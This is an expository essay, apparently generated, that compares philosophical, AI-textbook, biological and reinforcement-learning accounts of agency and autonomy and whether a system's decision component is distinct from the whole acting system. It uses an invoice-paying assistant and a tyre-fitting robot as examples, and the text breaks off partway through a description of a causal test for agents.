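# Agency and autonomy in AI systems: is the part that decides distinct from the system that acts?

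## The question and the words it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The word covers thermostats as well as robots, but AI companies now apply it mainly to software that combines a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, with tools through which the text has effects. People who write about how much agency and autonomy such systems have use both words in different ways.

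One can describe a system of this kind as a single thing that acts, or as a part that chooses what to do plus the equipment, permissions and people through which the choice takes effect. An engineer who thinks of the agent as the language model will test the model, while one who thinks of it as the whole arrangement will also check what the bank account permits.

### An assistant that pays invoices

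Suppose a firm uses a software assistant to pay its suppliers. A software loop called the harness calls the language model, passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. When an invoice arrives by email, the harness gives the model the text of the invoice and a list of the firm's open orders. The model replies with a request to pay a supplier £4,200 from the trading account today. The harness passes the request to a banking tool, which makes the transfer with the firm's credentials. The harness then returns a confirmation to the model, which moves on to the next invoice.

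*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines a tool call as an agent's response that triggers a tool to run. The payment request is a tool call, though crediting it to "the agent" and not to the model already slightly favours one of the two descriptions. Neither the model nor the banking tool can pay anybody alone. If the same model ran in a chat window with no connection to a bank, the request would only appear on the screen, and the banking tool has no way to pick a supplier.

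Four questions about the assistant are easy to run together.

1. What selects the action? The language model does. It is the decision component, the part of a system that selects what to do, and its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to the action it selects. The acting system is larger: it is the model together with the harness, the banking tool and the permissions through which the model's choices take effect.
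2. What can the system touch? It can read one mailbox and one list of orders, and it can pay existing suppliers from one account. That is its reach.
3. Who checks it? A bookkeeper looks over the week's payments every Friday, after the money has gone. Nobody directs or approves the individual steps, so the assistant has considerable independence from supervision.
4. Whose goals does it serve? The firm's. The firm is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf a system acts. The assistant has no self-set goals, meaning goals that a system generates itself and does not receive from someone else.

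The word "principal" comes from law and economics. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the examples of attorneys who act for clients and directors who owe duties to shareholders. People delegate when they lack the skill for a task or when delegation is more efficient, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025).

Two variants of this case each change one thing. In the first, a clerk must approve each payment before the harness passes it on. The model, its policy, the bank account and the firm's goals stay the same, but independence from supervision drops almost to nothing. In the second, there is no clerk and the Friday review continues as before, but the firm gives the banking tool access to the payroll account and lets it add new payees. This increases reach a great deal, although the model and the level of supervision are unchanged.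 A misread invoice could now send the staff's wages to a stranger, where before it would have meant paying a known supplier twice.

The other two answers can also change. The firm could replace the model with a fixed rule (pay whatever matches an open order, on its due date) and keep the access, the Friday review and the purpose the same. It could also sell the whole arrangement to another company, which would then be the principal. Systems that set their own goals are further off. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, observe that people still specify most of the goals of current AI systems, which are free to choose only sub-goals and plans.

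Reach and supervision are harder to separate than they appear in the variants. If reach depends only on tools, data and permissions, the system can reach the account even when a payment has to wait for a clerk. But the firm could get much the same protection by letting the banking tool draft payments and withdrawing its permission to send them, and that safeguard would count as a limit on reach. It is still useful to keep the questions apart, because a firm can answer one without answering the rest.

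Several recent frameworks draw similar distinctions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality as distinct dimensions of an AI agent. Chai and Railton list decision-making and autonomy separately among the seven capacities that make up agency. Usage elsewhere is looser, sometimes for good reason. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats "agent" and "autonomy" as almost interchangeable, because autonomy is the only component of agency that its experiments vary. That is harmless within the experiments, but applying the same usage to the invoice assistant would leave out the second variant.

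### Agency as the capacity to act intentionally

On the standard conception in philosophy, a being has agency if and only if it has the capacity to act intentionally. Schlosser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, allows a very broad sense in which agency is almost everywhere, since things act on one another whenever one changes another. The standard conception owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, and Davidson's work also laid the groundwork for a standard theory of intentional action. On that theory, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. The requirement that they cause it in the right way excludes cases like that of a climber who intends to rid himself of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by the intention that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement,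 but he did not drop the man on purpose.

In a 1971 essay collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) tests for agency by asking whether what a person did was intentional under at least one description. If a man empties his cup on purpose, believing that it holds tea when it holds coffee, spilling the coffee is his act even though he never meant to spill coffee. If he spills it because someone jiggles his hand, it is not his act. By this test, a clerk who pays a forged invoice in good faith is the agent of that payment.

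Davidson's view of where an action ends also bears directly on the invoice assistant. In his example, a queen moves her hand, which empties a vial into the king's ear, which kills him. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions, some of which mention more of its consequences than others. He calls this the accordion effect, a term he takes from Joel Feinberg. He concludes that "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature", though in a 1979 note he warned that the sentence is misleading out of context. On this view, when a clerk clicks "pay", the movement of her finger is the whole action. "She paid the supplier" is still a true description of it because of what the bank's computers did next.

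Other philosophers put the boundary elsewhere. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, imagines a patient with paralysis who tries to move an arm and fails. The body is part of nature too, and it may not respond, so perhaps we never do more than try. By contrast, according to a passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011), skiing is an activity that extends beyond the body, not a bodily movement that causes skis to move, and even walking requires a surface. Philosophers therefore don't agree on the line between the one who acts and the equipment even for human beings, and they are unlikely to supply a ready-made one for software.

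Davidson restricts the accordion effect to agents. If Jones swings a bat and sends a ball through a window, Jones broke the window, and we do not say that the bat did. So if the language model is more like the bat than the clerk, the payment is somebody else's act, presumably someone at the firm's.

Philosophers disagree about this mainly because they disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. On Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist view, ascribing mental states to a thing is appropriate when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour, and Schlosser sees no obvious obstacle to extending that view to machines. Realists require internal states with the right representational content, and Schlosser thinks it far from obvious that artificial systems have them. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on Dennett's approach but notes that it makes agency seem to depend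 on the observer. He asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent.

The literature is divided again on language models. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of accounts of both, but concedes that theories tying the mind closely to human psychology may not allow it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that such systems have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. Even if a model's words map reliably onto things in the world, the model may not be performing that mapping intentionally. The disagreement is more about what counts as a belief than about what the systems do, so better models alone will not settle it.

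Some writers on AI avoid the problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give an account of AI agency that does not require human-like mental states. Their example is a robot that finds its way around a room without having anything like a person's beliefs about the room. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, rejects the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight and instead uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has agent-like features.

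One philosophical dispute comes very close to asking whether the part that decides is the agent. David Velleman argued that the standard theory leaves the agent out. He looked for a mental attitude that could play the agent's role and settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that a desire cannot be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. For Mele, the human agent is simply a human being who acts. His reply looks decisive against desires, but less so against a language model, which does select a payment and can first write out the considerations for and against it. The claim that only the whole assistant is an agent therefore needs a further argument.

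### Agents and autonomy in the AI textbooks

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, ask for much less than intentional action. An agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Inside it is a program, a function that implements the mapping from percepts to actions. The program runs on an architecture, which makes the percepts available to it and feeds its choices to the effectors. Their summary is a formula:

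agent = architecture + program

The program is the decision component, and the agent is roughly the acting system. Under this formula, it is a mistake to call the language model in the invoice example the agent, because the model is only one term of the sum and the harness belongs to the other. At least in the simplest case, the goal is in neither term, because outside observers apply the performance measure to judge the agent's behaviour.

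The AI companies follow the same pattern, at least in the definitions that Lassiter and Bent collect. OpenAI and Anthropic both define agents as systems. OpenAI stresses that these systems accomplish tasks independently and on someone's behalf, which concerns the third and fourth questions. Anthropic stresses that language models direct the process and the use of tools, which concerns the first. Anthropic's definition therefore treats the whole system as the agent but gives control to a part of it.

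Russell and Norvig use autonomy in another sense. They write that a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They imagine a clock whose manufacturer knew that its owner would fly to Australia on a certain date and built in a mechanism to shift the hands by six hours. The clock does the right thing, but the intelligence seems to belong to the designer. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a later wording of the idea, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts and learning.

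Russell and Norvig acknowledge in a footnote that people also call a machine autonomous when nobody is directly controlling it, but say that their own sense is stronger. Many other authors use the weaker sense. ArtInt's *Agents Situated in Environments*, a page of an online AI textbook, defines an autonomous agent as one that acts in the world without human intervention, and calls a system with a person in the loop semi-autonomous.

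Russell and Norvig's sense of autonomy is not strictly stronger than ArtInt's, because a system can be autonomous in either sense without being autonomous in the other. The version of the assistant that pays by a fixed rule, with no clerk, is autonomous by ArtInt's definition because it runs without human intervention. It has next to no autonomy by Russell and Norvig's, since the designer worked out its responses in advance. A version that learns from every payment a clerk rejects, but can pay nothing without the clerk's approval, is autonomous by Russell and Norvig's definition but not by ArtInt's. The original assistant is harder to classify. It reads each invoice and responds to what it finds there, but how it responds comes largely from training that took place before the firm ever used it. When Russell and Norvig wrote their definition in 1995, they had no pressing need to settle whether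 such training counts as the system's own learning or as its designer's prior knowledge.

Moral philosophers often use "autonomy" to mean self-government, and some formal theories allow agents that have no autonomy at all. Because "agency" and "autonomy" have so many senses, they are clear only when tied to a named author's definition. The plainer terms from the invoice example are enough everywhere else.

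### Fact, convention or error

Is the split between the decision component and the acting system a fact about systems, a useful convention, or a source of error?

The invoice assistant seems to support the first answer because its model is a separate piece of software. The firm can replace the model, and can test it before connecting it to a bank. A few edits to a permissions file can also change the assistant's reach without changing the model.

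But the line between the part that decides and the part that acts does not always match the boundary between software packages. Suppose the harness drops every invoice above £10,000 before it reaches the model. The harness then does some of the selecting, so the decision component is no longer just the model. Similarly, the clerk in the first variant can refuse any payment, and so surely has a part in choosing which ones go out. An earlier edition of the ArtInt textbook counts an advice-giving computer and the human who carries out the task as a single agent. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems", and are willing to treat a clock as an agent if that helps. If "agent" is a tool for analysis, dividing an agent into parts may be one too, and people could reasonably divide it differently for different purposes.

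A more practical worry is that the split causes errors. A firm might test the model thoroughly, find its choices sensible and conclude that the assistant is safe, although nobody has checked what the banking tool will accept. A subtler problem is that new tools can change the model's choices, because a language model normally observes a description of the tools it may use. If the firm gives the assistant access to the payroll account, the model may start to select payments that it never selected before, even though its policy is unchanged. Tests on the old set of tools would not have shown this. How far the split can be trusted therefore depends on whether the model's choices stay the same when its tools change, which can be checked case by case.

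## Luck and d'Inverno's 1995 hierarchy: agents with and without autonomy

By the mid-1990s, researchers were building systems of many interacting programs and robots but had no agreed terms for them. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) complained that people in the field often used "agent" and "autonomous agent" interchangeably. The word "agent" itself also had different meanings. One researcher used it for a persistent piece of software with a specific purpose, and another used it more loosely for an integrated reasoning process.

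Luck and d'Inverno thought this usage hid a real difference between things that pursue a goal because somebody else has a use for them and things that come up with their own goals. They called only the second kind autonomous, regardless of how closely anyone watches them.

### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno wrote the theory in Z, a notation that software engineers use to specify programs. Z is based on elementary set theory, so the main ideas are easy to express using ordinary sets.

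An attribute is any perceivable feature of the world. The environment is the set of all such features, and an action is a discrete event that changes it. The lowest tier of the hierarchy is the object, which has some attributes and some actions that it can perform:

object = (attributes, capableof)

A coffee cup is white, stable and made of china, and it can support things and hold liquid. "Action" has a weak sense here, since a cup performs an action by holding coffee.

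A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, and the theory represents it as a set of attributes. An agent is an object with at least one goal:

agent = object + goals, where goals ≠ ∅

The goal can belong to a person using the object or be implicit in a design, so it does not have to be inside the object. Dictionaries define an agent both as something that produces an effect and as "one who acts for another", and the theory builds on the second sense.

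An autonomous agent also has motivations:

autonomous agent = agent + motivations, where motivations ≠ ∅

A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead to new goals. Greed, for example, can lead to the goal of robbing a bank, but it is not itself a goal because it does not describe a state of the world. Under these definitions, anything autonomous is an agent, but an agent need not be autonomous.

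An agent also needs a way to get from goals to actions. The theory gives it a function, agentactions, which takes the agent's goals, what it currently perceives and the environment, and returns a set of actions. One condition applies:

agentactions(goals, percepts, environment) ⊆ capableof

Whatever the function selects must be something that the object can do. The selected actions then change the environment, and the agent selects again. In an autonomous agent, the motivations determine which selection function it has:

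agentactions = autoactions(motivations)

If its motivations change, the agent may act differently in the same situation, even with the same goals.

The selection function is a policy, and capableof is close to reach. The theory therefore separates choosing from being able to act, but the agent is the whole object, not just the part that chooses. Luck and d'Inverno also hold capableof fixed for as long as an agent exists, so any change to it would mean a different agent. Giving the invoice assistant access to the payroll account would make it a new agent, even with the same language model inside. This is an odd way to describe a change of permissions, but requiring new tests for each new agent is a sound rule.

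### The cup and the robot

A cup that sits unused on a table is an object. If someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee, and if someone turns it upside down on a stack of papers, it becomes an agent for holding them in place. When the use ends, it becomes an object again. Luck and d'Inverno imagine a half-full cup of lemon tea in a café. A waiter who thinks it belongs to a customer sees an agent storing the customer's tea and leaves it there, while one who thinks nobody wants it sees an object and may clear it away. The cup satisfies a goal in the first case, but it does not possess one in either. It can never be autonomous, because it cannot generate goals.

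Without a power supply, Luck and d'Inverno's robot is an object that can do little more than support things or weigh them down. With power but no goal, it can move its actuators only at random, so it is still an object. It becomes an agent once it has a goal, such as riveting a panel onto a hull.

The robot needs motivations to become autonomous. The example has three: achievement (fitting tyres to cars on a production line), hunger (maintaining power levels) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). Normally the robot generates goals to fit tyres. When its power runs low, it may replace its current goal with recharging, and when it is close to overheating, it can generate a goal to pause for a while. For long stretches it may do exactly what a robot with a fixed goal would do, but its goals come from its motivations.

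### Where borrowed goals begin

If a thing is an agent because it serves another agent's goal, that other agent must have got the goal from somewhere. If it got the goal from a third agent, the same is true of the third, and so on without end. The regress stops at an agent that generates the goal from its own motivations.

*Engagement and Cooperation in Motivated Agent Modelling* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1996) applies the idea to chains of tools. Suppose someone uses a terminal to run a program that searches a database for a library book. The terminal, the program and the database are "server agents", which serve the goal of locating the book but have no autonomy. Every such chain has to start with an autonomous agent, in this case the person using the terminal.

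The invoice assistant forms a similar chain. Someone at the firm wants the suppliers paid, and the harness, the language model and the banking tool each serve that goal. All three are agents in this theory, and so is the assistant as a whole. The theory therefore gives no reason to choose between the part that selects and the system that acts.

The regress argument validly shows that if chains of borrowed goals are finite, some agents must generate goals. But those agents could all be human, so the argument doesn't show that a machine can start a chain.

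### Does the cup empty the word?

Luck and d'Inverno accept that their definition covers rocks as well as cups, and they count a rock as an agent while someone is using it to hammer in tent pegs. Donald Davidson would have disagreed, since he denied that a bat can be the agent of a broken window. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, raises the general worry that the concept stops distinguishing anything if agency is present wherever an observer can identify a preferred state.

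The label "agent" does exclude whatever nobody is using. It also has a practical purpose, which the 1996 paper illustrates with a pencil. If a colleague is writing with her pencil, it is her agent, and anyone who wants to borrow it has to negotiate with her, probably without success if she has an urgent deadline. Luck and d'Inverno remark that "robot" could replace "pencil" throughout. But if the robot were autonomous, one would have to negotiate with the robot itself.

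In this theory, "agent" means little more than "in use for some purpose". The term describes a relationship and gives almost no information about what the thing can do. People who ask whether a language model is an agent usually want to know about its capacities, and a yes will not help them much, since a spreadsheet is also an agent by this definition. It is more informative to ask whether something is autonomous.

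### Motivations that a designer installs

The robot's "achievement" is fitting tyres, which is what the factory's operators want from it. Its "hunger" means keeping its power level up, which looks like a state of affairs and therefore a goal. It seems a designer could make any agent autonomous by calling its standing goal a motivation.

The 1995 paper left open how motivations produce goals. *Autonomy*, a later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, fills in some of the detail. Each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or may vary, as hunger rises when an agent goes without food. The agent may act on its strongest motivation, or it may have to act on any motivation that passes a threshold. It then searches a repository of known goals for those that best satisfy its motivations. "Generating" a goal can therefore mean retrieving one from a repository, and the designer of a factory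 robot presumably filled that repository. Luck and colleagues accept that designers can guide an autonomous agent by choosing its motivations, and say that in this way "control is on-board".

The motivations may still be the robot's own. People did not choose to feel hunger either, so coming from outside the system is not enough to disqualify a motive. The 1996 paper suggests a better test, which is whether the system can refuse. A secretary's help to a manager counts as cooperation because the secretary can withdraw it at any point, which a terminal cannot do. The overheating robot passes in a way, since it stops fitting tyres when the line still needs them. But if the designer wanted it to stop at that temperature, it is following another instruction when it stops. *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy* (Cummins, 2014) argues that no litmus test separates goals that arise within a system from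 goals imposed on it. For a robot this simple, the objection succeeds. The formal condition requires only a non-empty set of motivations, so meeting it cannot show whose motivations they are.

### The reply on degrees of autonomy

Meanwhile, other researchers treated autonomy as a matter of degree. Luck and colleagues describe one scheme in which an agent has complete autonomy if it makes a decision alone, less autonomy the more parties share the decision, and none if it only follows commands. They call this the weak view because it equates autonomy with independence.

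On Luck and d'Inverno's strong view of autonomy, a system either can generate its own goals or cannot. They say they are ignoring possible degrees of goal generation, which is a significant omission. They argue more convincingly that dependence does not remove autonomy. An autonomous agent can form the goal of deferring to an expert, or even of accepting a supervisor, if that serves its interests. For example, a person who follows a doctor's advice can still set goals.

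They concede that independence is a useful approximation in practice, since engineers can measure and adjust it. They also warn that strong autonomy could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles. The two senses of autonomy are easy to confuse, and the 1995 paper itself mixes them near the end, where it says the autonomy of software agents depends on both functioning independently of users and modifying their own goals.

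### When agency requires autonomy

Theoretical biology offers an account with the opposite order. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for an agent:

1. Individuality: the system itself, and not an observer, marks it off from its surroundings.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of what it does.
3. Normativity: it regulates what it does by norms that its own organisation generates.

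A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease fail the third, because the person's body produces the movements but no norm governs them. A kitten whose mother pulls it closer for warmth fails the second, because the movement is good for the kitten but the mother causes it.

The second condition is the hardest to pin down, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still doing something. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions that shape how they affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

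dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S) for a period T, where p is part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical because each side changes under the influence of both. The third breaks the symmetry because, for a time, the system's own state changes some of the conditions, as a diver's muscles do at the edge of a cliff. Gravity then takes over, as it does for someone who falls off by accident without having altered the conditions.

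An autonomous system, in the sense used here, is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated. This sense differs from both the 1995 one, which concerns self-set goals, and independence from supervision. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. Such a system can fail to keep going, so things can go well or badly for it, which is the source of its norms. According to *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), a system first individuates itself, which defines norms of viability, and then regulates its dealings with the environment by those norms.

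An agent is then an autonomous system that regulates its exchanges with the environment in ways that help to sustain it. This reverses the dependence in the 1995 hierarchy. Every agent must be autonomous, so the coffee cup cannot be one, but an autonomous system need not act as an agent, as when a cell merely undergoes osmosis. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounds agency in self-maintaining organisation, from the first protocells to human beings.

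This account also rests on a regress argument, this time about observers. If a system needs an observer to say where it begins and ends, something must also say where the observer begins and ends. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes the same argument and reaches the same conclusion, that an agent has to define its own identity. Robots usually don't. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, people usually call a robot an agent only because its frame holds the parts together and its performance meets standards that an observer or designer finds useful.

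They do not limit agency to living things, and allow that the network could consist of patterns of brain activity or social habits. But a label and a rule would not be enough to make a machine an agent. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which tries to build up to these conditions for a software agent on a blockchain, claims only that the agent's cryptographic key provides individuality. A halting condition imposed from outside does not give the agent its own norms. The hunger that a designer gives a robot seems to fail for the same reason.

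Barandiaran and colleagues also exclude a central controller that regulates the rest of the system by a fixed norm, because it acts as an outside constraint. By that standard, a separate decision component of this kind counts against calling a system an agent.

Cummins objects that whether something counts as an agent depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is the whole family of cats, the source of the kitten's movement lies inside it, and the family may qualify as an agent. He admits that a family may not be a good example of an autonomous system, but the general problem remains, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes this dependence its central claim. He also argues that the second condition is circular, because saying that a system "engages in" modulation already describes it as an agent.

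### Autonomy as the absence of a principal

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026) defines autonomy by facts outside the system. Ferreira calls an agent autonomous when no principal holds a mandate over it, and delegated when one does. A mandate is a record, created by the principal's own act, of what the agent may do on the principal's behalf, and the principal can revoke it. The origin of the agent's goals makes no difference, so an agent that received all its goals from someone else can still be autonomous if that person kept no authority over those goals.

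To be an agent, a system must have standing commitments, perceive its situation, appraise to some extent what matters in it, choose within constraints, and revise in response to feedback. A thermostat's setpoint is a minimal mandate, which makes the thermostat a "delegated system", but it is not a delegated agent because it lacks appraisal. A self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, no matter how well it drives by itself.

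Ferreira separates the mandate from ownership. An owner can have the power to switch an agent off without having authority over what it does, and is responsible for an autonomous agent because nobody else is. This distinction helps with accountability but can easily break down in practice, since an owner who can threaten to switch a system off may be able to direct it without any mandate. The paper is theoretical and includes no tests of whether people can apply the distinction consistently.

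### One robot under three definitions

Suppose the tyre-fitting robot, with its three motivations, also learns from past breakdowns when to recharge. It would then plausibly meet Ferreira's minimum for an agent. The factory assigns the robot's work and can revoke the assignment. The other rows of the table change the robot or its relation to the factory.

| Version of the robot | Luck and d'Inverno | Barandiaran and colleagues | Ferreira |
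|---|---|---|---|
| Has motivations; factory can revoke its task | Autonomous agent | Not an agent | Delegated agent |
| Has one fixed goal and appraises nothing; factory can revoke its task | Agent without autonomy | Not an agent | Delegated system, not an agent |
| Has motivations; factory gives up its authority but keeps the off switch | Autonomous agent | Not an agent | Autonomous agent |
| Has motivations and continually rebuilds the processes that keep it running; factory can revoke its task | Autonomous agent | Autonomous, and an agent | Delegated agent |

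The fourth robot is hypothetical. It would have to sustain itself roughly as a cell does. Recharging its battery would not be enough, because its frame and program would survive even if it did nothing.

The robot has the same parts, software and motivations in the first and third rows, and would presumably fit tyres in the same way the next morning. Only the definition based on authority classifies the two cases differently, and an engineer could not tell them apart by examining the machine. In the second row, the factory's authority is the same as in the first, but the robot can no longer replace one goal with another. An inspector who wants to predict whether it will leave the line to recharge needs to know about that change, and cannot learn of it from the mandate alone.

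## Reinforcement learning: where the agent stops and its environment starts

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards by trial and error, the person who sets up the problem draws that boundary, usually very close to the part that decides.

### The loop and the rule of absolute control

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook, call the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes how the two interact. At each time step t, the agent receives a state Sₜ, which represents the environment's current situation, and selects an action Aₜ. One step later the environment returns a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and a new state Sₜ₊₁. The result is a sequence:

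S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, ...

The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it selects action a in state s. A second function describes the environment:

p(s′, r | s, a)

This is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the agent took action a in state s. For this probability to depend only on s and a, the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

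Sutton and Barto generally treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors, linkages and sensors, and a person's muscles and skeleton. It also includes the machinery that computes the reward, even if that machinery is inside the robot, because the reward defines the task. The boundary does not depend on what the agent knows, since someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Sutton and Barto's agent is therefore only the component that makes decisions, whereas Russell and Norvig's wider definition would include the motors.

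The rule places everything downstream of the agent's commands in the environment, but it doesn't determine which commands count as the agent's. In one of the chapter's examples, a learning system runs a vat of bacteria by sending target temperatures to lower-level controllers that work the heaters. It has absolute control over the targets, though not over the temperature itself. In another example, the actions are the voltages that drive the joints of a robot arm. Sutton and Barto accept that the boundary can go in different places for different purposes, and say that one robot may contain several agents, with the decisions of one forming part of the state that another faces. In an exercise, they ask readers whether a driver's actions are turns of the wheel, tyre torques, muscle twitches or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer.

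Robotics has a similar convention. LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, define an agent as something with a physical body, but then draw a boundary between its internal "brain" and an external world that includes the body. One of their examples is a robot on a number line:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + θₖ

Here x is the robot's position, u is the step it commands, and θ is a disturbance between −½ and ½. If the robot commands a step of 1, it moves between ½ and 1½. The disturbance appears in the equation for the world, so any error in the movement counts as coming from the world.

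### A gear that misfires one time in ten

Suppose a robot moves along a track of numbered squares and earns a reward of 1 for each square it advances. Its controller sends the command "forward" at every step. A worn gear randomly changes 10% of these commands to "stay" and passes on the rest, and the robot carries out the resulting command.

Sutton and Barto would put the gear in the environment. The action is then the command, and for a robot on square s:

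π₁(forward | s) = 1

p₁(s+1 | s, forward) = 0.9 and p₁(s | s, forward) = 0.1

The robot advances with probability 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and stays with probability 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

One could also put the gear in the agent. The action is then what comes out of the gear:

π₂(forward | s) = 0.9 and π₂(stay | s) = 0.1

p₂(s+1 | s, forward) = 1 and p₂(s | s, stay) = 1

The robot advances with probability 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and stays with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, as before. The probabilities of whole journeys are also the same under both descriptions. For example, the robot has about a 35% chance of advancing ten times in a row.

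This is not a peculiarity of the numbers. Write c for the command, m for the movement, g for the gear and w for the rest of the world:

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(c | s) × g(m | c) × w(s′ | s, m), summed over all commands c and movements m

The gear belongs to the environment if we group g with w, and to the agent if we group g with π. The product is the same either way, so we can assign any component between the decision and the outcome to the agent or the environment without changing the distribution over outcomes.

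Where we draw the boundary does change how we judge the agent. If the gear is outside the agent, the agent chose "forward" every time and never chose wrongly, but if the gear is inside, the agent chose wrongly 10% of the time. A record of the robot's positions is consistent with both descriptions.

The record also fits a robot with a perfect gear and a controller that commands "stay" one time in ten. An engineer can rule that robot out by reading the signal on the wire, but she can't determine from the signal whether the gear is part of the agent, because that depends on what she wants to know. A programmer looking for bugs has good reason to leave the gear out, because the code is correct, while a customer who bought the whole robot can fairly complain that it stalls one time in ten.

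A person can be in the same position as the gear. Suppose a clerk rejects a tenth of the payments that the invoice assistant requests. If the clerk counts as part of the environment, the agent asked to pay every invoice and its environment blocked some, but if the clerk counts as part of the agent, the agent held back a tenth of the payments itself.

### What moves with the line

The robot's average reward is 0.9 per step wherever we draw the line between agent and environment. If the gear is part of the environment, no policy can earn more than 0.9, so the agent is optimal. If the gear is part of the agent, a policy that always moves forward would earn 1 per step, so the agent is not optimal.

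In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) makes the general point with examples about sensing. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before a neural network sees it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or the agent. A fixed policy gets the same reward either way, but the optimal policy and the optimal value function can change. The optimal value function gives the expected future reward of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

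Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and a single available action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner predicts 0.5 in both. If the boundary makes the situations distinct states, the prediction is wrong in each. If it merges them into one state, the reward is random and averages 0.5, so the prediction is exactly right. The learner does the same thing in both cases, yet a standard kind of theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5 with the merged state and only −0.5 with distinct states, which is useless because rewards never fall below 0. Jiang proves guarantees that do not depend on the boundary, but he doesn't recommend giving up those that do, which are mathematically easier.

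A mismatch between boundaries can also do practical harm. Researchers sometimes train a system to imitate a planner that can copy and restore the full memory of a game simulator. If that memory includes the random-number generator, the planner can look ahead to every "random" event. An imitator that sees only the screen cannot do this, and Jiang shows that the planner's demonstrations can be completely useless to it.

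Statistics can't always find the boundary without a human choice. A Markov blanket is a set of variables between the inside and the outside of a system. Once we know their values, the inside gives us no further information about the outside. In the robot, the command meets this condition, because nothing else in the controller helps us predict the next position once we know the command. The movement that comes out of the gear also meets it. Clark says in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that, for biological agents, the Markov property doesn't pick out a unique or stationary boundary.

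The boundary may also shift as a system learns. Suppose the controller can detect a misfire and repeat the command. It then needs about 1.1 commands on average to advance one square, so it can do this almost at will. A modeller could reasonably start to count advancing a square as an action. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, similarly suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent's control and understanding grow.

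### A causal test for agents

Changing a system's circumstances might show where the agent stops when watching it does not. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose counting a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit meets this test, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

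Their main example has much the same structure as the gear. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so right is the better choice. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has time to learn this will switch.

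The test turns this into a procedure. It separates the variables that describe what happens, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, from "mechanisms", which describe how each variable depends on its causes. The probability of slipping is a mechanism, and so is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter then does three things:

1. She changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and sees whether the decision rule responds. Here it responds both to the ice and to where the cheese tends to be.
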